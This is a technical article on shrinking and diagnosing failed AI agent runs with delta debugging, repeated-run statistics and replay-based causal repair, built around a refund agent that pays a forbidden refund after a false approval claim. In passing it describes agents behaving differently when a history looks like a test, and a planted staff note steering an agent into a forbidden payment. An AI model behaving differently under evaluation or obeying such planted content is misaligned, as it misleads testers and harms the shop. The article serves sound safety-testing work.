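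Zhang and colleagues compared ddmin and ProbDD on 76 benchmarks and attributed ProbDD's greater speed to the tests it skips. Most of these either keep only one small part of the input, which rarely reproduces the failure, or repeat an earlier attempt. A simpler version of ProbDD that replaces the probabilities with counters performed equally well.

However, ProbDD doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result, because it never retries an element after failing to delete it on its own. Suppose a history contains a reminder of the refund rule and, later, a note that withdraws the reminder. Deleting only the note puts the reminder back into force, and the failure disappears. Once the reminder is deleted, the note can be deleted too, but ProbDD will keep the note if it tried to delete the note alone first.

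Retrying seems to matter little in practice. On the CrashFixer patches, a version of TRIM that went through each level only once matched the full version's result in 96.4% of cases and used about 8% fewer tests. A tester who needs a 1-minimal result can use a fast method first, then delete single events until no further deletion succeeds.

### How a reduction goes wrong

Deleting steps can replace the original failure with a different one, so the tester decides in advance what counts as "the same failure". The Debugging Book, an online textbook, does this when it reduces the expression 1 + 2 * 3 / 0 to 3/0, counting only a division by zero as a failure.

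Two forbidden refunds that match on the rule, the tool and the order can still have different causes. Suppose a history also contains a reply from the approval system that lists no approval for the order. In the original run, the agent received this reply and paid the refund anyway, because of events 3 and 6. If the procedure deletes the reply, the agent may pay because nothing in the history now shows that the approval is missing. The procedure can then delete event 6 as well, and the checker will still report the same failure.

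As a precaution, the tester can protect from deletion any event from which the agent learns that the refund isn't allowed, just as they protect the rule itself. They can also put deleted events back into the shortened run, a few at a time. In this example, restoring the system's reply would make the failure disappear, which would reveal the drift.

Mathai and colleagues observed a similar problem with code. Every patch that TRIM shortened passed the tests available during deletion. But when they applied hidden tests to 330 repairs of ordinary Python projects, three that had been correct before shortening failed. The rate is low, but it depends on the quality of the tests, and a checker for agent behaviour may be less thorough.

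Deletion can also produce a history that would never occur in practice. If only events 3 and 6 remain, the conversation consists of an old approval for another order and a customer's claim that a manager has approved the refund, with no greeting, request or order lookup. The agent may then ask what the customer wants. In that case, the failure disappears for a reason unrelated to the refund rule, and ddmin keeps the greeting or the request as though it had helped cause the violation.

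The agent may also treat such a bare history as a test. If this makes it more careful, ddmin will keep irrelevant events that make the conversation look real, because the agent won't fail without them. The agent may instead become less careful because no real money seems to be involved, in which case the shortened run may fail more readily than a real conversation would. It is unclear how often agents react this way. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal it because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer.

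Testers can reduce this problem by replacing events instead of deleting them. They can swap an irrelevant message for another ordinary message of similar length, and keep the greeting, request and order lookup in every candidate. The replacement text could also influence the agent, so it is worth trying several versions.

After the reduction, the tester can also place the remaining events in a few new, ordinary conversations. If the agent makes the forbidden refund there too, the failure doesn't depend on the unnatural shortened history. If the agent doesn't make the refund, either the reduction removed something that mattered or the failure occurs only in the artificial context.

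## Shortening when the agent does not fail every time

With the refund agent's real failure rates, a single run no longer gives ddmin a definite answer. A history that contains both events 3 and 6 leads to the forbidden refund in 60% of runs, and any other history does so in 5%. A run can therefore pass when both events are still in the history, or fail when one or both have been removed.

### Why one run per candidate is not enough

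On the eight-event refund run, ddmin tested 16 candidates, and four contained both event 3 and event 6. If the tester runs each candidate once, the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The chance that at least one of the other 12 fails is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so all 16 verdicts are right only 7% of the time.

Running each candidate five times and counting any failure makes the tester less likely to get all 16 verdicts right than running each candidate once. Each of the four candidates with both events fails at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, so the tester recognises all four with probability 96%. But the other 12 candidates also get five runs each, and the chance of at least one failure among those 60 runs is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The chance of getting all 16 verdicts right therefore falls to 4%.

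It works better to require several failures. If a candidate has failure rate p, the chance of at least k failures in n runs is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With ten runs and a threshold of three failures, this is 98.8% for a rate of 60% and 1.2% for a rate of 5%.

| Runs per candidate | Failures needed | All four recognised | At least one of the 12 wrongly accepted | All 16 verdicts right | Total runs |
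|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% | 46% | 7% | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 96% | 95% | 4% | 80 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 13% | 83% | 160 |
| 20 | 6 | 99% | 0.4% | 99% | 320 |

A wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection. If the tester wrongly rejects a candidate, an irrelevant event stays in the history, but ddmin may still delete it later. A wrong acceptance removes an event that mattered, and ddmin never restores deleted events. Suppose ddmin wrongly accepts events 1 to 4 in the first test. Event 6 is then missing from every later candidate, so each one fails 5% of the time. With the three-failure threshold, ddmin will probably find nothing more to delete and return those four events as a 1-minimal result.

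Longer ddmin searches need stricter thresholds because they test more candidates. If ddmin tests 100 candidates that each fail 5% of the time, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one is 69% under the ten-run rule and 3% under the twenty-run rule.

Rarer failures require even more runs. If the agent broke the rule in 15% of runs with both events instead of 60%, the ten-run rule would detect each candidate containing both events only 18% of the time. Matching the error rates in the third row of the table would take roughly 170 runs per candidate, or about 2,700 in total.

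### What the arithmetic assumes

Like the estimate of a single failure rate, these figures assume independent runs and a constant rate for each candidate. In the extreme case, records left over from earlier runs make all ten runs of a candidate end the same way, and the ten runs give no more information than one run. Resetting the environment before every run prevents this.

A model update during the reduction can look like the effect of a deletion. To detect an update, the tester can alternate runs of the candidate with runs of the full history, so that the update affects both.

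The tester can also remove some of the variation before repeating anything. *Chronicle* (2026) does this with cut-point replay, which runs new code at chosen steps and reuses the recorded results for all other steps. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, replaying every step from the record reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model.

During shortening, the model has to run live, but the shop could return the recorded result of the order lookup. The failure rate then applies only to the agent's behaviour given that result. If deleting an event would change the result, the lookup has to run live too.

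### Getting the same verdict from fewer runs

With the ten-run rule, the tester can stop as soon as the verdict is certain, accepting the candidate at the third failure or rejecting it at the eighth run that does not fail. A candidate with both events takes about five runs on average, and any other takes about 8.4. This cuts the total for the refund case from 160 runs to about 120 without changing any verdict.

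Extending a test because the result looks promising, such as after two failures in ten runs, makes a candidate that rarely fails more likely to reach the failure threshold. A candidate with a 5% failure rate has a 1.2% chance of reaching three failures within ten runs, but a 19% chance within 30. The maximum number of runs therefore has to be set in advance, together with the threshold.

If ddmin stores only "passes" for a candidate, it repeats any mistake in that result whenever the same candidate comes up again. Storing the counts of passes and failures is better because later runs of the candidate can add to them, with a threshold that accounts for the larger number of runs.

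The repetitions are still needed even if the events are ranked beforehand. Cha and colleagues' ranking method assumes deterministic replays, and they note that random traces would need confidence intervals for each event's influence. They also report that replaying the run is more accurate than their predictions when the budget is large enough.

### A rule tested on phone apps

Software testers faced this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (2016), Clapp, Bastani and colleagues shortened sequences of 500 random taps that reached a particular screen in an Android app. Many of the apps behaved differently from one launch to the next.

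Their version of ddmin first runs the original sequence 20 times and gives up if fewer than 15 runs reach the screen. It then runs each candidate up to 20 times and accepts it if at least 18 runs reach the screen. The shortened sequences had three to five taps on average. With 15 simulated phones working in parallel, a reduction took about 24 hours on average for popular apps and 14 hours for open-source ones.

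For example, one food-delivery app shows an address box on about half of its fresh launches. The shortened sequence has three taps and reaches the login screen whether or not the box appears. Without the box, the first tap opens the login screen and the other two do nothing. With it, the first tap only types a space that is never used, the second closes the box, and the third opens the login screen. If a tester ran each candidate sequence once and the box didn't appear, the second and third taps would look irrelevant. An agent's history can also contain events like these, such as a reminder that matters only when a lookup fails.

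To see how much the repetitions mattered, Clapp and colleagues took 28 shortened sequences and shortened them further with one run per candidate. Eight became shorter, going from an average of 8.75 taps to 6.25, but their average success fell from 17.25 out of 20 runs to 9.38. In one video app, removing one of the 11 taps reduced the number of successes from 18 to one.

Even with 20 runs per candidate, errors accumulate across tests. They estimate that a sequence that passes the 18-of-20 test once has a more than 95% chance of having a true success rate of at least 85%. But a reduction may rely on many such tests, and after 20 of them the simple lower bound on that probability is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They therefore ran each final sequence 20 more times. Most did well, but one succeeded only seven times, although the procedure had required 18.

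Random behaviour also makes it impossible to guarantee an exact 1-minimal result. A shorter candidate's rate can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, so there is no limit on how many runs it might take to tell whether the rate is above or below it. Clapp and colleagues instead accept an "approximately 1-minimal" result, whose rate may be slightly below the threshold (by five percentage points in their example), provided that removing any one event leaves a rate below the threshold. In one case, one method returned a sequence of five taps and another returned four of those taps. After 300 more runs of each, the estimated rates were about 89% and 84%, so whether the fifth tap is necessary depends on the threshold the tester chooses.

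The 18-of-20 rule doesn't suit the refund case. A history with a 60% failure rate would pass only 0.4% of the time, so the procedure would reject almost every candidate. The threshold for an agent has to be based on the failure rate of its original history.

### Stochastic delta debugging

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, compare each candidate with the original instead of using a fixed threshold. They work with machines controlled by software, and their basic method has five steps:

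1. Run the original test repeatedly and group similar failures into clusters. Choose the largest cluster as the failure to preserve.
2. Discard everything after the failure.
3. Remove the first half of what remains and run the rest 30 times.
4. Compare these runs with the original ones. Fisher's exact test compares how often the chosen failure occurred, and the Mann-Whitney U test compares the measured characteristics of the failures.
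5. If the candidate still produces the same failure about as often, keep it and try to remove more. If not, put some of the removed part back. Halve the size of the change each time.

Fisher's exact test uses the counts of failures and passes in two sets of runs to calculate how likely a difference at least that large would be if the true failure rates were equal. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the measurements from both sets together and checks whether those from one set tend to be higher. For the shop, Fisher's test might compare 18 refunds in 30 runs with 15 in 30, and the Mann-Whitney test might compare the amounts refunded.

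The clustering in the first step handles an original test that can fail in several ways. But choosing the largest cluster is a poor rule for red-teaming, because the most frequent failure isn't always the most important. If the agent usually refunds $240 and occasionally refunds $10,000, the shop may care more about the rare failure. The tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as the same failure.

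The method also deletes less than ddmin because it only moves the starting point. On the refund run, it could at best shorten the history to events 3 to 8, including the four irrelevant ones. It is most useful as a quick first pass on a very long history, before ddmin removes events from the middle.

### Accepting first and checking later

Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so Valle and colleagues also tried an optimised version that first runs each candidate once. If that run produces a failure from the chosen cluster, and its measured value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average for the earlier failures, the method accepts the candidate provisionally and continues. It runs the candidate 30 times only if the single run doesn't reproduce the failure. If the 30 runs don't reproduce it reliably, the method goes back through its stored candidates until it finds one that does.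 If it has run the final candidate only once, it checks that candidate before returning it.

The experiments covered two systems. The first was a program that decides which elevator answers each call. It uses a random search, so the same day of traffic can lead to different decisions. Each of its six tests covered a full day, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The second was a small rover that steers by camera in a simulator, on three tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Its randomness comes mostly from the simulator and from delays in processing images and passing messages. The rover failed a test if it left the track. Each method ran ten times on each of the nine tests.

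The optimised version had a lower median running time on all nine tests, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. It also shortened five of the tests significantly more. The time savings were clearest in the elevator tests where the failure came late, which left more to remove. Valle and colleagues still recommend the slower method when behaviour varies a lot from run to run.

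A third version starts the reduction from moments when the system is at rest, such as when all the elevators are still. This helped in one elevator test and slowed another by an average of about 43 minutes. It made no significant difference on the rover, which rarely comes to rest at the same point in every run. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be a point between tasks, with no tool call in progress.

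For the refund agent, provisional acceptance would only reduce the total from 480 runs to about 420, before counting any rollbacks. Twelve of the 16 candidates don't preserve the failure, and most of their single runs would trigger the full check.

Rejecting candidates early instead takes fewer runs. The tester runs each candidate five times, drops it if none of the runs fail, and completes the 30 runs only for the others. This takes about 250 runs in the refund case, but it has a 4% chance of dropping at least one of the four candidates that contain both events.

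### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Suppose the agent fails in 18 of 30 runs with the full refund history and in 10 of 30 with a shortened candidate. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. A tester who accepts every candidate whose failure rate isn't significantly lower would accept this one, although the observed rate dropped from 60% to 33%.

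The same rule becomes more permissive as the tester does fewer runs. With five runs each, three failures against none gives a p-value of 0.17, so the tester would accept a candidate that never failed.

Valle and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference doesn't prove equality, but they make the point about comparing their algorithms, not about accepting candidates. For failure rates, they reduce the problem by also limiting the odds ratio to 1.68. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of passes. The full history has 18 failures and 12 passes, and the candidate has 10 failures and 20 passes, so the odds ratio is 3 and this limit would reject the candidate. The Mann-Whitney step has no such safeguard. It treats a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that the failures are alike, but the p-value can also be that high because there are too few failures to compare.

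The odds-ratio limit sometimes rejects candidates that fail as often as the full history. If the full history failed in 18 of 30 runs, a candidate has to fail in at least 15. A candidate whose true failure rate is still 60% does so 90% of the time, so the tester has only a 66% chance of accepting all four such candidates in the refund case. The ten-run rule accepts all four 95% of the time, but it also has a 62% chance of accepting a candidate whose failure rate has halved to 30%.

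Statisticians use non-inferiority tests for this kind of decision. The tester first states the largest acceptable loss, then accepts a candidate only if the data make a larger loss unlikely. If the refund tester will accept losing half the original rate, the lower end of the candidate's 95% Wilson interval must be above 30%. With 30 runs, this requires at least 14 failures. Under this rule, more runs make a good candidate more likely to pass, and a small sample no longer gives a bad candidate a better chance of passing.

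### Why a shorter run can fail more often

In Valle and colleagues' experiments, the shortened tests reproduced the chosen failure more often than the originals in every scenario. In three of the six elevator tests, both the basic and optimised methods reached a reproduction rate of 100%. On the rover, the optimised method's median rate was 100% on two tracks and above 80% on the third.

They hypothesize that every extra step gives the system another chance to behave differently for reasons unrelated to the failure, so a shorter test leaves fewer such chances. The experiments don't isolate this effect.

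The rover's failure rate may also rise because the shortened test begins after something has already gone wrong. The test starts the rover at a position and heading recorded during a failed run. If the rover was by chance already drifting towards the edge of the track at that point, every shortened test starts with that drift. The higher failure rate then doesn't show that the earlier part of the run was irrelevant. The same can happen with an agent when the tester restores a late state that includes a mistake the agent makes only occasionally.

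Selection can also raise the reported rate, as it does in a search, so the final result needs fresh runs.

In the refund case, deleting the six routine events wouldn't raise the failure rate above 60%, because they don't affect it. It is still unknown whether shortening generally makes agents fail more reliably. Results from elevators and rovers don't settle this, because those systems, unlike agents, don't read the deleted text as context for their next decision.

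### Comparing a prefix with the start of the run

If a late starting point can contain the mistake itself, the tester needs to know how the failure rate changes along the run. *Before the Fall*, listed by the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a measure called the delta-minimal failing prefix. It compares the failure probability from a point in the run with the failure probability from the beginning:

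Δ(t) = F(h_t) − F(h₀)

Here h_t is the history up to step t, h₀ is the starting state, and F is the probability that the agent fails when it continues from there. The aim is to find the shortest prefix after which failure is clearly more likely.

For example, suppose that 10% of refund conversations contain the old approval and 5% of customers falsely claim one, independently of each other. From the start, the agent breaks the rule in about 5% of runs. After event 3 brings in the old approval, the failure rate is about 8%, because the customer may still make the claim. After event 6, it is 60%. The rate is 2 to 3 percentage points above its starting value after event 3 and 55 points above it after event 6, so the minimal failing prefix ends at event 6.

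*Before the Fall* tested agents built on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and email, and inventory. It sorted failed runs into three groups. In the first, failure becomes more likely partway through the run. In the second, the agent tends to fail from the start, so there is no later turning point to find. The third consists of unstable runs, for which replays don't support either conclusion.

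The study also examined runs with "soft" faults, in which the experimenters disturbed the evidence, the agent's memory or a tool's arguments without directly causing a violation.

| Failed runs | Failure became likelier partway | Failed from the start | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 with soft faults | 7 | 20 | 23 |

The method could identify a turning point in only about half of the natural failures and 14% of the soft-fault runs. These shares may be quite different for current agents, because the models date from 2024 and the samples are small (the 95% Wilson interval for the share of unstable natural failures is 14% to 48%). But the second and third columns still matter for shortening failures. If the agent fails equally often from the start, deletion will remove nearly everything except the task, which suggests that the problem lies in the instructions,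 the tools or the model.

Locating a turning point takes many runs. Shen and colleagues, who measured the chance of success along failed coding runs, used an average of 331 continuations per trajectory. They ran eight continuations from each of a series of checkpoints, then concentrated on the largest drops in that chance and raised the number to 32 at both ends of the biggest one. The biggest of many noisy differences is usually overstated, and in 34 of 47 trajectories the estimated drop shrank with the extra runs until another, less thoroughly tested drop became the largest.

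The number of steps left can also distort the comparison. An agent that continues from step 80 of a 100-step limit has only 20 steps to finish its task, which can make it more likely to fail. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements with the full limit restored. For a safety requirement, having fewer steps left can make failure less likely, because the agent has fewer opportunities to break the rule.

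### When to stop and call a trace unstable

The following rule combines these precautions, with numbers chosen for the refund case. A different failure rate would need different numbers, and nobody has tested this exact combination on agents.

1. **Check the replay.** If re-executing the recorded actions doesn't reproduce the recorded results, don't shorten the trace. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 trajectories and dropped the rest.
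2. **Measure both ends.** Run the full history 30 times, and run a version with ordinary events in place of all the deletable ones 30 times. If both fail often and at similar rates, report that the agent fails from the start. If the full history fails only slightly more often, estimate how many runs would separate the two rates and stop if the budget doesn't cover them.
3. **Shorten with fixed limits.** Set the number of runs, the threshold and the total budget before the first deletion. For the refund, ten runs and three failures are reasonable.
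4. **Confirm the result with fresh runs.** Run the shortened history 30 more times and require at least 14 failures. If it falls short, return to the last longer history and check that one in the same way.

Without rollback, this takes about 250 runs. At five minutes each, that is roughly 21 hours of running time, which the tester can split across several copies of the environment.

The tester should call the trace unstable if the same history fails at clearly different rates on different occasions. For example, if it fails in 18 of 30 runs on Monday and 8 of 30 on Tuesday, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02, and something other than the history has probably changed. The tester should also call the trace unstable if the rollback reaches the full history, or the budget runs out, before any shorter version passes the fresh check.

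A low failure rate alone doesn't make a trace unstable. An agent that breaks the refund rule in a steady 10% of runs has a stable failure, though shortening it takes many runs. For an unstable trace, the tester should keep the full transcript and record the number of runs and failures for every history tested, including histories that failed the fresh check.

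## Testing what caused the failure

Even after fresh runs have confirmed the shortened refund history, the tester doesn't know why events 3 and 6 together lead to the forbidden payment, or what the shop should change.

At least two explanations fit. The old approval may show the agent that managers approve refunds at this shop, so it accepts the customer's claim. In that case, the shop could instruct the agent to ignore customers' claims about approvals. Or the customer's message may make the agent look for an approval, and it mistakes the old one for approval of the current order. If so, the shop could make the approval system display order numbers more clearly.

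The tester can separate these explanations by editing one event and leaving the other alone:

| Edit | If the agent believes the claim | If the agent mixes up the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Event 3 becomes a staff note that managers often approve refunds of this size, with no order named | Failure rate stays near 60% | Failure rate falls |
| Event 6 becomes a request to check whether a manager has approved the refund | Failure rate falls | Failure rate stays near 60% |

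A placebo edit, such as rewording event 3 without changing its meaning, should leave the rate near 60%. If it doesn't, the agent is sensitive to the exact wording, and the results of the other two edits are hard to interpret. Running the two edits, the placebo and the unchanged version 30 times each takes 120 runs.

### Joint and alternative causes

Li and colleagues, who search for every smallest repair of a failed run, call the full collection a "minimal repair family":

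F = all sets S of 1 to q events from C such that h(S) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every smaller set T inside S

Here C is the set of events that the tester can replace, and q is the most events the tester will replace at once. The function h(S) is 1 if, after the tester replaces the events in S, the run succeeds in at least a chosen share of repeats, and 0 otherwise. In the refund run, the family is {3}, {6}, so replacing either event repairs the run. If each event were enough on its own to cause the failure, the family would contain only {3, 6}, because the tester would have to replace both.

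A repair has to disable every set of events that can cause the failure. In the earlier run, either three messages together or a planted staff note alone leads to the refund, so the smallest repairs change one of the messages and the note: {1, 8}, {2, 8} or {3, 8}. Because ddmin returned only the three messages, changing one of them would seem to be enough.

Li and colleagues' search method, GCJR, works on groups of agents that send each other messages:

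1. It takes a graph of which events depend on which, and discards events that can't affect the failure.
2. It replaces each remaining event alone with a correct version and re-runs the later steps.
3. It then tests pairs, skipping any pair that contains an event whose replacement already worked alone. It considers only pairs from different agents in which neither event depends on the other and both feed into a later step.

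On 90 simulated workflows with 6 to 14 replaceable events, GCJR found the same families as an exhaustive search of single events and pairs, using an average of 25.3 replays instead of 56.3. Li and colleagues also ran 24 cases with four agents built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GCJR again found every family and reduced the average number of model calls from 21 to 10. A language model that read the log without re-running anything found a third of the families and none of the joint repairs.

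These conditions are favourable because the experimenters had planted the errors, so they had a correct version of every message, and because the graph was complete. When they hid 10% of the graph's edges at random, the share of families that GCJR recovered exactly fell from 1.000 to 0.552. The search also finds no joint repair when one faulty message depends on the other, and a test on 30 extra workflows confirmed this.

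With a single agent, the rule about different agents would exclude every pair, so the tester has to try them all. The eight-event refund run has 37 versions to test: the unchanged run, eight single replacements and 28 pairs. At 30 runs each, that is 1,110 runs. The shortened history has only four versions, which take 120 runs. Shortening it takes roughly 250 more, for a total of about 370, or a third as many. However, if the shortening removed a second cause, that cause is missing from all four versions.

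### Comparing a repair with a placebo

A diagnosis that blames one of the agent's own actions predicts that a different action at that step would have changed the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this prediction into a benchmark. Its agents work in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The benchmark tests a second model, the diagnoser, as follows:

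1. The diagnoser reads the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed, but not which check it failed. It names one step and one replacement action.
2. A program restores the state before that step by re-executing the recorded actions. It confirms that every observation matches the record byte for byte.
3. The program carries out the replacement, and the same agent continues alone with the same settings. This happens five times.
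4. The program does the same with the agent's original action at that step, again five times. These runs are the placebo.

The program discards or shortens free text in the replacement action, so the diagnoser can't simply send the agent instructions. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ), with both sums from j = 1 to k

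Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement action, aₜ is the agent's original action, and k is 5. Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A program, not a language model, judges the outcome by comparing the final state with the expected one, including each refund to the cent.

In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an email with missing or incorrect content. Seven diagnosers replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded for each, compared with one of five placebo runs, which kept the original email. Each of the seven therefore scored 5/5 − 1/5, or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five placebo runs did, so it scored 0/5 − 3/5, or −60 points. The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43 because the agent wrote a new email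 after step 42 and sometimes got it right.

Five continuations are few for testing a single diagnosis. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.048 for five successes against one. Two other diagnosers made the agent look up an order at step 34 and had three successes against none, for a p-value of 0.17. The benchmark can use five continuations because it averages over many runs, but a tester with one failure to explain needs more continuations.

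Canale and Soulis also selected runs that failed consistently. From 792 attempts, they kept failures that occurred in at least two of three tries, which left 78. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first point before an irreversible step and dropped every run that succeeded more than once in five continuations. The remaining 62 failed runs average 66 steps.

| Diagnoser | Causal repair (points) | 95% interval |
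|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | +40 to +63 |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | +38 to +59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | +37 to +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +35 to +59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +35 to +55 |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | +36 to +55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | +33 to +53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | +32 to +54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | +31 to +53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | +28 to +48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +26 to +47 |
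| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | +26 to +47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +22 to +43 |

The order of the models is unreliable. None of the 78 pairwise differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 84 runs. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would place it fourth. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Its average score barely changed, from +37.1 to +33.5, but its scores on individual runs moved by a mean of 21 points.

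When the program picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action there, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. So without a placebo for comparison, changing nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. With the placebo, the random choice scores −0.6.

A high score still doesn't identify where the failure began. In an example from the paper, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the amount are both valid repairs, but only the skipped policy explains the error. Agreement between models about the step is also a poor substitute for a test. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models favoured on 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but came eighth on causal repair.

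In five of the 62 runs, no model repaired the failure with a single action. In runs with three or more kinds of error, repairs gained an average of only 13.4 points. Failures that involved images were somewhat harder to repair, with a gain of 39.3 points compared with 47.0 for text alone. In about half of the image failures, the agent had never opened the image, and making it do so was often enough to repair the run.

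In a second experiment, five models supervised runs as they happened. Each model saw every irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 25 would have succeeded without intervention, and each intervention deducted five points from the supervisor's score. Gemini 3.8 Flash (+29.1) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (+27.5), a small model, did best, and GPT-6.1 Sol (+18.1) came last. On the 62 failing runs, without the deduction, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor than as a diagnoser. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference.

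All of these results come from one simulated shop and small agents, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. A stronger agent produced only three consistent failures in 210 attempts, and it usually avoided all three on replay. The running example wouldn't qualify either, because the shop's agent follows the rule in 40% of continuations, above the 20% limit. The formula still works for such a failure, but the effect is smaller and takes more runs to measure. If Y is 1 for every run that follows the refund rule, an edit that lowers the violation rate from 60% to 5% scores +55.

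When the requirement is a safety rule, an action that ends the conversation immediately would score just as well, because the agent can't break the rule after it stops. Canale and Soulis's checker avoids this problem by requiring the correct refunds. A safety tester should likewise record whether the agent completed the legitimate part of the task.

### Choosing which step to change

ReplayRCA leaves the choice of step to the diagnoser. *CausalFlow* instead tries every step except the last. For each one, a language model writes up to three small corrections, and the later steps run again. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success:

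CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if any of the K corrections of step sᵢ succeeds, and 0 otherwise, with K = 3

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing tasks. Letting the model revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of the programming failures, compared with 41.2% for the method, but made larger edits.

The 42.7% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, on the web and medical tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. In manual checks of 30 repairs from each set, 90.9% of its positive predictions were right on the web tasks and 86.2% on the medical ones. Second, the model that wrote the corrections could see the correct answer. When the answer was removed, results fell by 21 percentage points on the web questions and 6 on the medical ones.

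The responsibility score is also unsuitable for failures that don't occur on every run. In the refund case, three corrections to an irrelevant event would produce at least one success 78% of the time, the same as three unchanged re-runs, so about five of the six routine events would count as responsible. Comparing the success rate after each correction with the rate after a placebo avoids this.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, begin with a hypothesis. Their system is for teams of agents led by an orchestrator, an agent that makes plans and gives instructions to the others. It splits a failed run into trials, each of which starts with a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected error and rewrites the plan or an instruction to avoid it. The system restores the run to that point and continues it three times, then classifies the hypothesis:

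- Validated: at least two of the three runs succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer succeed, but at least two carry out the edit and get more than 20% further through the task's milestones.
- Refuted: at least two carry out the edit, but without that much progress.
- Inconclusive: anything else, usually because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

Under these rules, 49 of 234 hypotheses on three sets of web tasks were classed as validated, 16 as partially validated, 46 as refuted and 123 as inconclusive. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file and told the agent to open the file, which the agent had already done. In one inconclusive case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method could solve three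 cases that had been inconclusive.

The "inconclusive" category is useful because a failed repair doesn't refute a diagnosis if the agent never carried out the repair. But the rule for "validated" doesn't subtract the rate at which unedited runs succeed. If an agent had a 40% chance of success without any edit, at least two of three runs would succeed 35% of the time. Edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of the two harder sets, 27.5% on the easier one and 49.0% on a set of mathematics problems. Some of these successes may have been due to chance.

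Testing a diagnosis is better than comparing it with a human label when a run contains several errors, because more than one repair can work and a single label would mark all but one as wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 labelled failures from an existing benchmark and found the label uncertain in 14, often because the run contained several attempts with separate errors. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

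*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the test to revise the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, replays the run with a correction written for that diagnosis, and uses any change from failure to success as evidence when choosing the final diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same auditing model, with the largest gains on runs with clearly structured tool calls. According to Canale and Soulis, neither *REFLECT* nor CausalFlow reports a placebo at the same step, so a lucky continuation could confirm the wrong diagnosis.

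### Testing the cause in new tasks

Even a well-tested cause may apply to only one conversation. The shop's agent might confuse these two orders because their numbers differ by one digit, or it might accept unverified claims in many kinds of task. The tester can find out which by keeping the suspected cause and changing everything else.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this with "sibling" tasks, which differ from the original task but keep the condition suspected of triggering the error. In the paper's example, an agent analyses a table, computes a total and stops without saving the report. The suspected trigger is the requirement to save a file, so a sibling might ask for a database query with the result saved in a different file format. The same agent attempts each sibling up to three times, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs. An error that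 recurs several times in one sibling counts once.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least three siblings tested, and the error recurs in two thirds or more | Agent behaviour |
| At least three tested, and it recurs in some but fewer than two thirds | Weak |
| At least three tested, and it recurs in none | Specific to the task |
| Fewer than three tested | Unverified |

Huang and colleagues proposed 239 explanations for failures and started sibling tests for 119, but 25 of those had too few siblings for a full test. Of the other 94, 20 (about a fifth) recurred consistently enough to meet the standard for agent behaviour, 26 were weak, and 48 (about half) recurred in no sibling. A plausible explanation of a single run is therefore weak evidence about how the agent behaves in general.

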